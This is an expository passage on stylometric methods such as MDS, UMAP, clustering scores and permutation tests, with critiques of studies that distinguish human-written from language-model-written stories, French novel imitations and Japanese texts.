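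The older version, classical MDS, calculates the positions directly. If the measured distances are Euclidean, the map can shorten them but never lengthen them, so texts that appear close together may actually be far apart, but not the reverse. A visible gap between human and machine texts is therefore stronger evidence than a visible overlap.

Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, used classical MDS to compare human writing with that of seven language models. They preferred it to t-SNE, which concentrates on each text's nearest neighbours, because MDS is designed to reflect all the distances and its output is easier to interpret. Classical MDS also produces the same map every time from the same data, whereas versions that minimise stress from random starting positions may not.

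### UMAP and PaCMAP

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) introduced a method of the same name that also concentrates on neighbours. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method in two stages. First, the program links each text to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer texts. Then it arranges the texts as points on a plane, repeatedly pulling linked texts together and pushing randomly chosen unlinked texts apart.

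A UMAP map preserves many of the immediate neighbourhoods but not the distances between separate groups. If machine texts form two groups on the map, the size of the gap between them has little meaning. Setting a small number of neighbours brings out fine detail and can break the map into fragments, while a larger number gives more weight to the overall arrangement.

UMAP is especially unsuitable for judging whether machine texts are more uniform than human ones. It scales the links around each text separately, so a text whose neighbours are about 1.2 away can be linked to them as strongly as a text whose neighbours are about 0.3 away. This can remove much of the difference in spread between a varied group and a uniform one.

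Wang and colleagues developed PaCMAP to preserve more of the overall arrangement. It pulls each text towards its nearest neighbours and some "mid-near" partners, and pushes more distant pairs apart. To find a mid-near partner for a text, the program picks six others at random and takes the second closest. The mid-near pairs have a very large influence at the start, when the program sets the broad layout, and none in the final stage, when it refines the neighbourhoods.

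Wang and colleagues flattened a three-dimensional model of a mammoth onto a plane. T-SNE broke it into false clusters and UMAP distorted its overall shape, while PaCMAP kept both the general outline and details such as the toes. However, the mammoth has only three dimensions, and Wang and colleagues were testing their own method. PaCMAP uses the measured distances mainly to decide which pairs of points to pull together and which to push apart. Like UMAP, it doesn't try to reproduce those distances on the map.

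### What the colours show

Published trees and maps usually show each author or model in its own colour, but the clustering program does not use these author or model labels. Stylo, for example, takes the colour from the part of the file name before the first underscore, and O'Sullivan also took his colours from file names. A coloured figure therefore shows where the known groups fall, not that the program identified them. A single continuous cloud of points can look like two clusters if the points on the left are red and those on the right are blue.

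The visible groups on a map may also differ from the true ones. In *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, Iakovlev and Littvay (2026) used UMAP to map 1,109 reports that 282 analysts had written for the United States Congress. The most prolific analysts formed distinct islands, but several had more than one, probably because short and long reports follow different templates. Counting the islands without knowing the names would therefore have overestimated the number of authors. Machine texts can split in the same way. In Pawłowski and Walkowiak's PaCMAP map of French fiction, the machine texts formed two islands because the researchers had asked the models to lengthen some of the stories.

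A simple precaution is to colour the same map by other properties, such as topic or length. When Iakovlev and Littvay coloured theirs by topic, the islands matched the analysts much better than the topics. They also measured similarity in the full data, using a wider set of reports. The average was 0.83 between reports by one analyst on different topics, and 0.72 between reports by different analysts on the same topic. That comparison is stronger evidence of individual style than the map, because it doesn't depend on how UMAP arranged the points.

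### Measuring how well the groups match

To test whether a program has recovered the true groups, researchers can cut the tree into a fixed number of branches and compare them with the texts' known origins. The adjusted Rand index measures how consistently, across all pairs of texts, the clustering puts texts of the same origin together and texts of different origins apart, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1, and random groupings average about 0.

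The original four texts score 1. With X added, H1, H2 and X are on one branch of the tree, and G1 and G2 are on the other. Six of the ten pairs are correctly grouped or separated, but the adjusted index is only 0.17 because chance would produce considerable agreement with so few texts. In a collection of 50 human and 50 machine texts, one misplaced machine text would lower the index only to 0.96.

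The correction for chance is important because Ochab and colleagues found that a measure without it favoured trees cut into many small clusters. The score also depends on where the tree is cut. If one very odd human story joins the tree last, a cut into two branches separates that story from everything else, and the index will be close to 0 even if the remaining human and machine texts divide perfectly. Researchers should therefore report several cuts, not only the one with the best score.

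The silhouette measures how well each text fits its group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's mean distance from the other members of its own group, and b is its mean distance from the nearest other group. Values near 1 indicate a good fit, and negative values mean that the text is closer on average to another group. In the four-text example, G1's silhouette is (1.78 − 0.30) / 1.78 = 0.83, and H1's is (1.78 − 0.89) / 1.78 = 0.50. Both texts are equally far from the opposite group, so H1 scores lower only because the human texts are more varied. A lower average silhouette for human texts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they are harder to tell from machine texts.

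The silhouette also depends on how the researcher groups the texts. X, a machine text that the program placed in the human branch, scores 0.32 when grouped with the human texts and −0.32 when grouped with the machine texts. Grouping texts by their true origin is the right choice for measuring overlap.

Silhouettes also depend on which distances go into the formula. Iakovlev and Littvay reported silhouettes of 0.41 for analysts and −0.31 for topics, but they calculated them from positions on the UMAP map, where UMAP had already pulled neighbours together. Silhouettes from the original distances could well be lower.

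### Checking whether the groups are stable

Adding a single word to the word list can change a dendrogram. Eder (2026), in *From Texts to Networks*, illustrates this with dendrograms based on 136 and 137 words, and notes that a dendrogram has no built-in validation.

One response is a bootstrap consensus tree, which Eder and colleagues used on the novels from the American South. Stylo runs many cluster analyses, each on a different band of the word list, such as words 50 to 150 and then words 100 to 200. If the consensus tree keeps every grouping found in at least half of the runs, a grouping found in 51% of them can look the same as one found in all of them, so the percentages are worth reporting.

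A consensus tree of this kind tests only whether the groups stay the same when the set of words changes. To test whether they also stay the same when the set of texts changes, the researcher can leave out some of the stories at random, repeat the clustering, and record how often each remaining text falls in the same branch.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a separation as large as the observed one. The researcher calculates a measure of separation, such as the mean distance between human and machine texts minus the mean distance within the two groups, then shuffles the labels "human" and "machine" among the texts thousands of times and recalculates the measure each time. If very few shuffles equal or exceed the original value, chance is an unlikely explanation.

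For the four-text example, the original value is 1.78 − 0.60, or 1.18. Four texts can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two give negative values. The true division therefore scores highest, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so it is not evidence. Ten human and ten machine texts allow 92,378 divisions, enough for a meaningful test. The labels must come from the known origins of the texts. Testing the clusters that the program found would be circular, since it built them by putting similar texts together.

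Some permutation tests respond to unequal spread as well as to different centres, so a significant result does not always mean that the centres differ. In the earlier example, machine texts lie in the middle of the human range, and the average distance is 1.2 between human texts, 0.7 between machine texts and 1.0 between the two kinds. The distance between the groups is therefore 0.05 larger than the average of the two within-group distances, 0.95. In a large enough collection, shuffling the labels will rarely produce a gap of even 0.05, and the test will report a significant difference.

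PERMANOVA, a widely used permutation test that compares variation between and within groups, can have the same problem, particularly when the groups differ in size. Researchers can check for this by separately testing whether one group is more spread out around its centre than the other. If the spreads differ, a significant PERMANOVA result could mean that the machine texts are more uniform than the human texts, that the two groups have different centres, or both.

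## The short-story experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama

O'Sullivan found that machine-written stories mostly group apart from human ones. He used a public collection that others had assembled, and several of its features affect what the finding means.

### The stories

In *Experimental narratives* (2023), Nina Beguš compared how people and language models continue the same story. Her two prompts are based on the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue. In one, a human creates an artificial human and then falls in love with it. In the other, a different human falls in love with the creation. Both come with the instruction "Please continue the story", and neither gives any character a name or a gender.

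Beguš collected the human stories on June 11, 2019, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the 250 participants wrote one story, half of them for each prompt. All were from the United States and spoke English as their first language. Beguš asked them for 150 to 500 words, though the form only enforced a minimum of 1,000 characters, a little under 200 words. She wanted ordinary writers rather than professionals. "I was interested in that averageness," she told Jason Pohl, who wrote about the study for the University of California.

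The models received the same prompts, apparently without the word limit. Beguš first generated stories with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and later added some from Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta.

| Writer | Stories | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 250 | June 2019 | 150–500 words requested |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | March 2023 | About 300 words |
| GPT-4 | 40 | March 2023 | About 500 words |
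| Llama 3 70B | 50 | May 2024 | Typical length not given |

Beguš used ChatGPT for the GPT stories, so "GPT-3.5" here means the instruction-tuned chatbot, not the base model. She kept the default settings for both GPT models and 40 of the Llama stories, and changed them for the other ten.

The human stories date from June 2019, which is a major strength of the collection because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. Researchers who collect stories today can't rule out its use. Beguš cites Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, who estimated in 2023 that a third to a half of the workers on the same website used language models for their tasks. If ChatGPT had written some of the "human" stories, they could have clustered with the machine stories and looked like an overlap in style.

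The date doesn't rule out other kinds of copying. Beguš found that 11 participants had taken some of their text from websites and eight had commented on the idea instead of writing fiction. O'Sullivan does not mention removing any of these texts, although an essay about the film *Her* may well use common words differently from a story.

### Repeated plots

Beguš studied the content of the stories rather than their word frequencies, and found that the GPT models repeatedly generated much the same story. A typical one opens with "Once upon a time" and introduces a brilliant scientist in an unnamed futuristic city. The scientist builds a humanoid, one of the characters falls in love with it, society disapproves, and the story ends with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries". Names also recurred, with GPT-3.5 calling the artificial human Ava, like the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, in 10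 of its 20 stories for the two-character prompt.

The human stories varied much more. Eleven dealt with grief and 25 with loneliness, and some opened in the middle of the action, as in "Sam didn't know she wasn't human." Their quality also varied widely. Many were poorly structured or full of misspellings, and Beguš considered the storytelling in the weaker ones comparable to GPT's.

GPT-3.5's plots were the most repetitive, and Beguš writes that its stories "hardly differed from each other". GPT-4 wrote longer stories in richer language, but they all followed a general scheme that she could outline paragraph by paragraph. She found Llama's stories almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's.

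These findings make it harder to interpret a tight cluster of machine-written stories. If a model tells the same story 40 times, the word rates will be similar partly because the events are similar. People and models started from the same prompts, but only the people developed them in many different ways.

### The analysis and its results

O'Sullivan counted the 100 most frequent words in the collection and did not measure sentence length, punctuation or grammatical structure. One script calculated Burrows' Delta for every pair of stories and built a dendrogram with average linkage. A second script made an MDS map from the same kind of distances. He then described the patterns in the two figures.

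In the dendrogram, each model's stories grouped together, and the three model groups belonged to a broader machine group. The human stories formed looser groups. On the map, the human stories were also scattered over a wide area, while each model's stories were closer together. GPT-4's stories were more tightly grouped than GPT-3.5's.

The exceptions came mainly from GPT-3.5. O'Sullivan reports that isolated GPT-3.5 stories fell "within or near human clusters", but that most still formed a recognisable group of their own.

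Surprisingly, the models separated from one another as well as from people. O'Sullivan found that Llama's and GPT-4's stories formed different groups, though Beguš could hardly tell them apart by reading them. Counts of common words may therefore reveal differences that a careful reader misses. But the two sets of stories also differ in ways unrelated to the models' usual styles. Beguš generated the Llama stories 14 months later, at Llama's default temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and a value of 0.5 favours the most likely ones, which may have made Llama's group tighter.

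The GPT-4 results also describe the model as it was on one day. When Beguš gave GPT-4 the same prompts again in May 2024, some of its stories had more dialogue, began in the middle of the action or took place in real cities such as San Francisco. More dialogue probably means more "I" and "you", so a new set of GPT-4 stories might fall in a slightly different place from the old one.

### Missing numbers

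O'Sullivan's main results are descriptions of two figures. He does not report how many GPT-3.5 stories fell among human ones, which is the most important omission for anyone interested in the overlap. A writer could reasonably call either two stories out of 40 (5%) or eight (20%) "occasional". Even an exact count would leave a lot of uncertainty because there are so few stories. If two of 40 overlapped, the true rate for stories generated this way could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

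The phrase "within or near" also leaves unclear whether O'Sullivan saw these stories in human branches of the dendrogram or only close to human ones on the map, which is weaker evidence. A list of the overlapping stories, with each one's distance to its nearest human and machine neighbours, would show how close they were. He also doesn't discuss how many human stories fell among the machine ones.

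O'Sullivan gives no measure of how well the groups match the stories' true origins, such as the adjusted Rand index or the silhouette, which makes it hard to say how clear the "clear divisions" are or to compare them with another study's. O'Sullivan also used only one word list, one distance measure and one linkage rule. Earlier tests on novels showed that changing any of these can move individual texts, and the overlapping stories are the most likely to move.

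O'Sullivan did not run a significance test either, but he concludes that language models can't yet write creative prose that is "statistically indistinguishable" from a person's, and his abstract describes their output as "statistically and stylistically identifiable". A permutation test could have supported the claim that the groups differ. With 380 stories and the pattern he describes, it would probably have been significant, so this omission matters less than the missing count. To show that individual stories are identifiable, however, he would have needed to test a classifier on new stories.

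His description of the collection as "balanced" is only partly right. The three models contributed similar numbers of stories, but there are 250 human stories and 130 machine ones. This imbalance has little effect on the distances, since a word that perfectly separated the two groups would produce a z-score gap of 2.11, compared with 2.00 for groups of equal size.

The unequal numbers matter more for the claim that human stories are more varied. Even if people and models varied equally, 250 points would usually cover a wider area of the map than 40, because a larger sample contains more extreme cases. For values that follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest is typically about 30% larger in a sample of 250 than in a sample of 40. The average Delta within each group doesn't grow with sample size, and O'Sullivan could have reported it for people and for each model. Human stories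 would quite likely still have been more varied by that measure, but they come from 250 different writers, so a single model would have to vary as much as 250 people to match them.

The stories and the scripts are both public, so other researchers can supply most of these figures without generating any new text.

### Pronouns, dialogue and words from the prompt

Even a list of 100 words probably included some from the stories' shared theme, such as "human", "artificial", "love" and "creator". The hundredth most common word in ordinary English makes up roughly 0.1% of a text, whereas a single use of "artificial" makes up 0.33% of a 300-word story.

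Such words could easily separate human stories from those written by models. A person who names the characters Adam and Eve in the first line has little need to repeat "the artificial human", while a model that stays close to the prompt may use the phrase throughout.

Pronouns raise a similar problem. In 24 of GPT-3.5's 40 stories, none of the characters has a gender, because the model kept to the neutral wording of the prompt. The human writers usually chose a male creator and a female creation. The genderless stories probably use "they" or repeat "the creator" where others use "he" or "she". O'Sullivan does not mention removing pronouns from the word list.

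Beguš also observed that the GPT stories of March 2023 contained little dialogue. Dialogue adds "I", "you" and contractions, so a story told in summary will use several very common words at different rates than a story with more dialogue.

The separation is still real, since the models' stories did avoid dialogue and keep characters neutral, and many readers would call these features of style. But they are different from the "latent authorial fingerprint" O'Sullivan describes, which is supposed to be present in everything an author writes. A user could change them with one sentence in the prompt, such as a request for two women who talk to each other. It would be useful to repeat the analysis without pronouns and words from the prompt. If the groups remained, the case for a deeper difference in style would be much stronger.

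O'Sullivan doesn't break Delta down by word, so his results show that the stories differ in how often they use common words, but not which words account for the difference.

### Possible reasons for GPT-4's tighter group

O'Sullivan suggests that GPT-4's stories were more alike because of improvements in its training data and architecture, and perhaps because it follows prompts more consistently. He attributes GPT-3.5's looser group to a "relative lack of refinement". These are reasonable guesses, but he did not test them, and he could not have checked the one about training data because OpenAI had not disclosed what either model was trained on.

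Beguš's account of how she collected the stories suggests some simpler possible explanations, one of which is length. A word's rate varies more by chance in shorter texts, about 29% more at 300 words than at 500. GPT-3.5's shorter stories would therefore look more scattered even if the two models were equally consistent. The same effect on the shortest human stories may account for part of the wide human spread.

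Another possibility is that Beguš's procedure produced two kinds of GPT-3.5 story. She generated half of each model's stories in one browser window and the other half in a new window each time. In the single window, GPT-3.5 continued the prompt as if it were the opening of the story, most often with a phrase such as "As the time passed". In new windows, it followed the prompt as an instruction and began a story from scratch. GPT-4 began from scratch in both cases. Mixing stories with and without gendered characters may have spread GPT-3.5's results further.

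Beguš found that GPT-3.5's plots were even more alike than GPT-4's, so repetitive plots can't explain why GPT-4's stories formed a tighter group. A model can apparently repeat a plot closely while how often it uses common words varies from story to story.

Researchers could easily test the effect of length by cutting every story to about its first 200 words, leaving out the few that are shorter, and comparing the average Delta within each group. They could also analyse the GPT-3.5 stories from the single window separately from the rest. If the GPT-3.5 group remained looser after both checks, the model itself would be a more convincing explanation. Either way, a tighter group isn't necessarily further from human writing, and explaining why some GPT-3.5 stories fell among human ones would need separate evidence.

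### "AI cannot fully write like a human"

In December 2025, O'Sullivan's university, University College Cork, announced the results in a press release titled *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human*. According to the release, "the most advanced models still fall short" of prose that blends in with human work. But the study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, which were not the most advanced models at the time, and the GPT stories were almost three years old. The Roscommon Herald made the claim sound even firmer with its headline, *UCC study confirms AI cannot fully write like a human*.

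In the article, O'Sullivan calls his results preliminary and asks for studies with broader collections, other prompts and newer models, "most notably, GPT-5". He acknowledges that fixed prompts may have pushed people and models towards particular plots and styles, and that many readers wouldn't consider crowdsourced stories properly literary. He also warns against using stylometry to police student work. The press release and the Roscommon Herald both repeat his call for wider testing, but only after the much more general claim in their headlines.

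In the press release, O'Sullivan says that ChatGPT's writing has a detectable fingerprint "even when ChatGPT tries to sound human". His experiment can't support this, because Beguš only asked the models to continue the story, not to imitate a person, adopt a particular author's style or avoid sounding like a chatbot.

The release also describes the work as the first to compare human and AI creative writing by literary stylometry, and O'Sullivan writes in the article that no earlier study had examined explicitly literary texts or used Burrows' Delta. But Rebora had already asked GPT-3 to imitate ten English authors in *GPT-3 vs. Delta* (2023), and found that stylometric methods could still distinguish the imitations from the authors' own writing. O'Sullivan's study is more distinctive for its design, in which ordinary people and several models responded to the same prompts.

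O'Sullivan compared word counts and did not ask anyone to judge the stories, so the study doesn't show that readers would notice the difference, although the headline could also give that impression. In August 2026, the Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* reported on research from Cambridge University Press that suggests readers would not. The two results are compatible, because a computer can easily measure small differences in the rate of "the" or "of" across hundreds of stories, even though readers don't notice them.

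More recent models can still have recognisable styles. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) tested whether language models could work out who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Argon identified with near-perfect accuracy which of the three biggest AI labs a text came from. This supports O'Sullivan's broad conclusion that models leave traces in their writing. It doesn't show that the same models would form separate groups in a dendrogram based on 100 common words, because a language model can use any feature of a text, including its ideas.

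## Tests in French fiction and Japanese public comments

The stories in O'Sullivan's study were short, in English and mostly by amateurs. Researchers in Poland and Japan have since tested passages from French novels, Japanese psychology papers, and comments sent to the Japanese government. Human and machine texts mostly separated in all three. The study of French novels also reports how consistent individual authors are, which bears on the claim that machine writing is unusually uniform.

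### French novels and their machine retellings

Pawłowski and Walkowiak took 744 samples from twentieth-century novels in French, about ten from each. Each sample was 15,000 to 20,000 characters long, or roughly 3,000 words. Fifteen of the novelists came from Europe and seven from Africa, and they included Georges Perec, Marguerite Yourcenar and the Senegalese writer Fatou Diome.

The machine texts retell the same passages. Each of five models first summarised a sample in about 500 words, then was asked to write a story of about 2,560 words from the summary in the style of the named author. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, and Cohere's Command R+ and Command A. Some requests failed, so the collection has 3,255 machine texts instead of 3,720.

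This design controls subject matter more tightly than a shared opening prompt, because every machine story follows the plot of a particular human passage. It is also a harder test than O'Sullivan's, because the models were told to write like the novelist.

Pawłowski and Walkowiak counted the most frequent words, weighted them by TF-IDF, and used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each text the most common label among the five texts closest to it. They used it to predict whether a text was human or machine-written, which of the six sources (people or one of the five models) it came from, and which novelist had written or inspired it. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the word lists they tried.

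| Words counted | Human or machine | Which of six sources | Author, human texts | Imitated author, machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.72 | 45.04 | 21.10 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 96.85 | 81.77 | 73.39 | 29.43 |
| 500 | 95.27 | 78.87 | 80.91 | 43.47 |
| 1,000 | 93.95 | 67.02 | 87.37 | 67.80 |
| 5,000 | 88.82 | 42.06 | 88.98 | 86.02 |

The best accuracy in telling human from machine texts was 96.85%, with 100 words. This is less impressive than it looks because always answering "machine" would score 81.4%, the share of machine texts in the collection. The result with five words is barely better than that. The result with 100 words is still a large improvement, with about 126 mistakes instead of 744.

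Pawłowski and Walkowiak don't report how many of the classifier's 126 mistakes were human passages and how many were machine stories. That breakdown matters for understanding the overlap, because the classifier would have misjudged 17% of the human texts if all the mistakes were human passages, but 4% of the machine stories if they were all machine-written.

The results for the six sources are easier to interpret because always guessing the most common source would score only 18.6%. The classifier scored 81.77% with 100 words, so the models differed from one another as well as from the novelists, even though all the models were imitating the same people.

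### Samples from the same novel

Each novel contributes about ten samples, so a passage's closest neighbours may well be other passages from the same book, which share its narrator, tense and characters. The classifier can then label a passage of Perec "human" because it resembles the rest of that novel, without detecting any feature common to human writing.

*CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, describes the usual precaution of assigning whole works to either the training or the evaluation data before cutting them into fragments, so that fragments of one text don't appear in both. Pawłowski and Walkowiak don't mention doing this. The strictest version for their collection would set aside all of one author's passages, along with every retelling of them, and classify them using only texts linked to other authors. Accuracy would probably fall, but only running the test would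 show by how much.

### Why short and long word lists give different answers

As the word list grows, the classifier gets worse at identifying the source of a text but better at identifying the author a model was imitating. Its accuracy on the imitated author rises from 29% with 100 words to 86% with 5,000.

The 100 most frequent words are mostly function words, and each model seems to use them at its own typical rates whichever novelist it imitates. The neighbours of a GPT-4o story in the style of Diome are therefore likely to be mostly other GPT-4o stories, many of them imitating other novelists such as Perec or Yourcenar, which makes the model easier to identify than the novelist.

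A list of 5,000 words also contains characters' names, places and objects from the plots. If a hero's name occurs 30 times in each of ten samples from a novel and in each of their 50 retellings, it occurs 1,800 times in total. In a collection of about ten million words, that is probably enough to put the name among the thousand most frequent words.

TF-IDF then makes the name count for more. In the version that adds one to the logarithm, the multiplier for a word found in 60 of 3,999 texts is about 5.2, compared with 1 for a word found in all of them. Thirty uses of the name therefore count as much as about 156 uses of "de". (Pawłowski and Walkowiak don't specify which version they used, but without the added one, five very common words could hardly have identified the source 45% of the time.)

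With a long list, the closest neighbours of a human passage can be its own retellings, of which there are up to five, one from each model. The classifier uses five neighbours, so if three or more are retellings, it labels the human passage "machine". This is a likely reason accuracy in separating human from machine texts falls to 88.82%. The same neighbours help the classifier identify the novelist, because the original passage and all its retellings are labelled with the same novelist's name.

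The 86% is therefore poor evidence that the models captured anyone's style. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) describes a similar problem in collections of fan fiction, where texts listed under different topics still share names and keywords. A method that only detects shared subject matter can then seem to recognise authors.

Researchers can't solve the problem just by discarding content words, because novelists differ in what they write about. Wang cites a comparison of eight novelists in which classifiers using only content words did about as well as those using only function words. Even the 29% accuracy with 100 words, several times what guessing among 22 authors would achieve, may partly reflect the plots. French pronouns such as "je" and "elle" are very common, so a summary that mentions a woman telling her own story could easily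 change how often they appear in the retelling.

A better test keeps the plot the same while changing the imitated author. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) did this with 96 short texts by Stéphane Tufféry that all describe the same bus journey in Paris. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each text in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier trained on short letter sequences from the three authors' own writing matched 66% of the rewrites to the intended author, compared with 33% by chance. It matched 76% of Mistral's rewrites and 56% of GPT-4o's. The plot can't explain this result, so the models did pick up some of each author's style, but much less than 86% would suggest.

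The same classifier was correct on about 97% of new passages by the three novelists themselves. However, each author's passages all came from a single novel, so it may have partly learned to recognise that novel (*Swann's Way* for Proust) rather than the author's general style.

### How consistent novelists and models are

Pawłowski and Walkowiak also measured the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour with the same author and the same source. They compared a passage by Perec with the most similar other passage by Perec, and a GPT-4o story in Perec's style with the most similar other GPT-4o story in his style. The table gives the average distances for the shortest and longest word lists they used in this comparison.

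| Source | 500 words | 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Novelists | 0.366 | 0.568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.384 | 0.625 |
| Command R+ | 0.402 | 0.654 |
| GPT-4o | 0.421 | 0.706 |
| Command A | 0.425 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.486 | 0.748 |

The novelists have the lowest averages, so each novelist's passages resemble one another more than any model's imitations of that novelist resemble one another. The difference is small for GPT-4o-mini (5% with 500 words) and about a third for DeepSeek-V3. This appears to be the opposite of O'Sullivan's finding that human stories were scattered and machine stories tightly grouped.

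Some of the difference probably comes from the design. A passage's nearest neighbour is usually from the same novel, with the same narrator and characters. The models never had the whole novel and wrote each story from a separate summary, so they could choose a different tense or invent different minor characters each time. This and the later requests to lengthen some stories would both tend to raise the machine distances.

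The figures also don't measure how much novelists differ from one another, for which the results with 100 words are more useful. The classifier identified the author of 73% of the human passages but only 29% of the imitations, which suggests that real novelists differ from one another more than a model's versions of them do. Pawłowski and Walkowiak compare the models to "a single mind" trying to imitate many voices. The figures support this comparison better than their broader conclusion that human authors remain "more original and creative", since word counts don't measure creativity. They also write that their results are not strong evidence for or against their hypotheses.

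### Many writers against one model

The French and English results are compatible because they measure different kinds of variation. Human texts differ both because each writer varies from one text to the next and because writers differ from one another. Suppose that, on some measure of style, each writer's texts have a standard deviation of 0.6 around that writer's own average, and the writers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard deviation for all the texts together is the square root of 0.6² + 0.8², which is 1.0. A model whose texts have a standard deviation of 0.7 would vary less than the writers as a group but more than any one of them.

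O'Sullivan's data can't separate the two kinds of variation, because each of the 250 human writers contributed only one story.

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) compares opening paragraphs from the New York Times with versions written by six models, including four sizes of Meta's first Llama. The models received each headline and the paragraph's first three words and wrote the rest. The researchers used counts of grammatical constructions to compare 12 journalists, each with more than 100 sentences, with one another and with the models. The journalists differed from one another more than a journalist typically differed from a model, and the models differed very little among themselves.

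Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that a model writes like an "average" human author. If so, machine texts would lie in the middle of the human range instead of forming a separate group. The human profiles came from far less text than the machine ones, which makes them noisier, but the researchers got similar results after reducing the machine samples to match. This check doesn't account for subject matter. Journalists cover different beats, such as sports or politics, while random samples from two models cover the same mix of headlines, so part of the difference between journalists may come from their subjects.

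Grouping models can also change the result. The journalists had a wider vocabulary than any one model, but a narrower one than the six models combined. In a sample of 25,000 sentences, the largest Llama model lacked 5,302 of the dictionary entries that the journalists used, and used 2,745 that they didn't. A sample of the same size drawn from all six models lacked 1,721 of the journalists' entries and contained 2,398 that they didn't use.

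Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Language"* that each model should be treated as a single speaker with an idiolect, meaning one person's habits of expression. They had models write about topics such as climate change and health misinformation, and found very different habits even among models of the same generation. On health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. A single "machine" group containing both models mixes different writers, much as O'Sullivan's human group did.

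Using Reddit posts and Reuters news articles, they found that one person's texts generally varied more than one model's, which is the opposite of the pattern in the French distances.

The tasks probably explain at least some of this disagreement. Rudnicka and Juzek's models responded to the same prompt up to 1,000 times per topic, while the human texts were not written to those prompts. In the French study, the models received a new plot each time, while the novelists were mostly continuing the same book. In both studies, the side with the more repetitive task looked more consistent. To settle whether a model varies less than a person, researchers would need many texts from each of several people and models, written for the same varied assignments and not extracted from a single long work.

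### Japanese academic papers

Japanese researchers have also studied AI-generated text in more formal genres. *Distinguishing ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)-generated and human-written papers through Japanese stylometric analysis* (Zaitsu and Jin, 2023) uses 72 passages of about 1,000 characters from psychology papers by 36 authors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 72 texts of similar length for papers with the same titles.

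Zaitsu and Jin measured pairs of particles (the small words that mark grammatical roles in Japanese), pairs of neighbouring parts of speech (such as a noun followed by a particle), comma positions and function words. They calculated Jensen-Shannon distances between the texts and used MDS to map the texts. Some human passages fell among the GPT texts on the maps for particles, commas and parts of speech. Few did on the map for function words, and none did when all four kinds of feature were combined.

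GPT-4's texts largely overlapped with GPT-3.5's and were no closer to the human texts, but O'Sullivan found that the two models formed separate groups. The academic format may have left the models less room to differ than a story did.

Zaitsu and Jin then used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random selection of texts and features. They trained it on all the texts except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every text. With function words alone, it was right 98.1% of the time, and its four mistakes were all human passages classified as GPT's. With all the features, it made no mistakes.

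The perfect score did not hold when Zaitsu and Jin divided the texts into ten parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. The average accuracy with all features was then 96.3%. Leaving out one text at a time also keeps other work by the same author in the training data, because the 36 authors contributed two papers each on average. A new author's paper might be harder to classify.

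### Japanese public comments

A 2025 study by Zaitsu and colleagues turned to comments on proposed government policies, a genre with fewer fixed conventions. It used 100 human comments from a government website, which Zaitsu and colleagues had also used a year earlier to test ChatGPT's imitations. In December 2024, they generated 50 comments with each of seven systems: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Llama 3.1 and Perplexity. The prompts gave only the consultation's title and a role, such as an ordinary citizen or a business person.

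They counted function words, pairs of parts of speech, and phrase patterns. A phrase pattern keeps the function words in a phrase but replaces each content word with its part of speech, so a phrase meaning "cat" plus a subject particle becomes "noun" plus that particle. These features leave out most of the subject matter, so the objection about plots and names applies less to these results than to those from the longer French word lists.

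Each kind of feature roughly separated human from machine comments on a multidimensional scaling (MDS) map. When Zaitsu and colleagues combined all three, the two groups did not overlap. A random forest classified 449 of the 450 comments correctly (99.8%), mislabelling one human comment as machine-written. Labelling every comment as machine-written would have been correct 77.8% of the time. The results remained stable when the researchers reduced the machine comments to 100 to match the number of human ones.

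Six of the systems overlapped heavily on the maps, while Llama 3.1 stood apart. Zaitsu and colleagues suggest that Llama's smaller size might explain this, but the range they give, 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), belongs to the first Llama models of 2023. They did not test the idea, and comparing several sizes of one model would be a better way to do so.

### GPT-4o and o1

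Zaitsu and colleagues expected o1, the more advanced of the two OpenAI models, to be closer to human writing than GPT-4o. The table gives each model's average distance from the human comments. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation of the distances. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Features | GPT-4o to human | o1 to human | Printed effect size | Recalculated |
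|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Part-of-speech pairs | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Phrase patterns | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All combined | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The article doesn't label the two distances in each pair, but it states that o1 was farther than GPT-4o from the human comments on every measure except phrase patterns. This is true only if the first distance in each pair is GPT-4o's.

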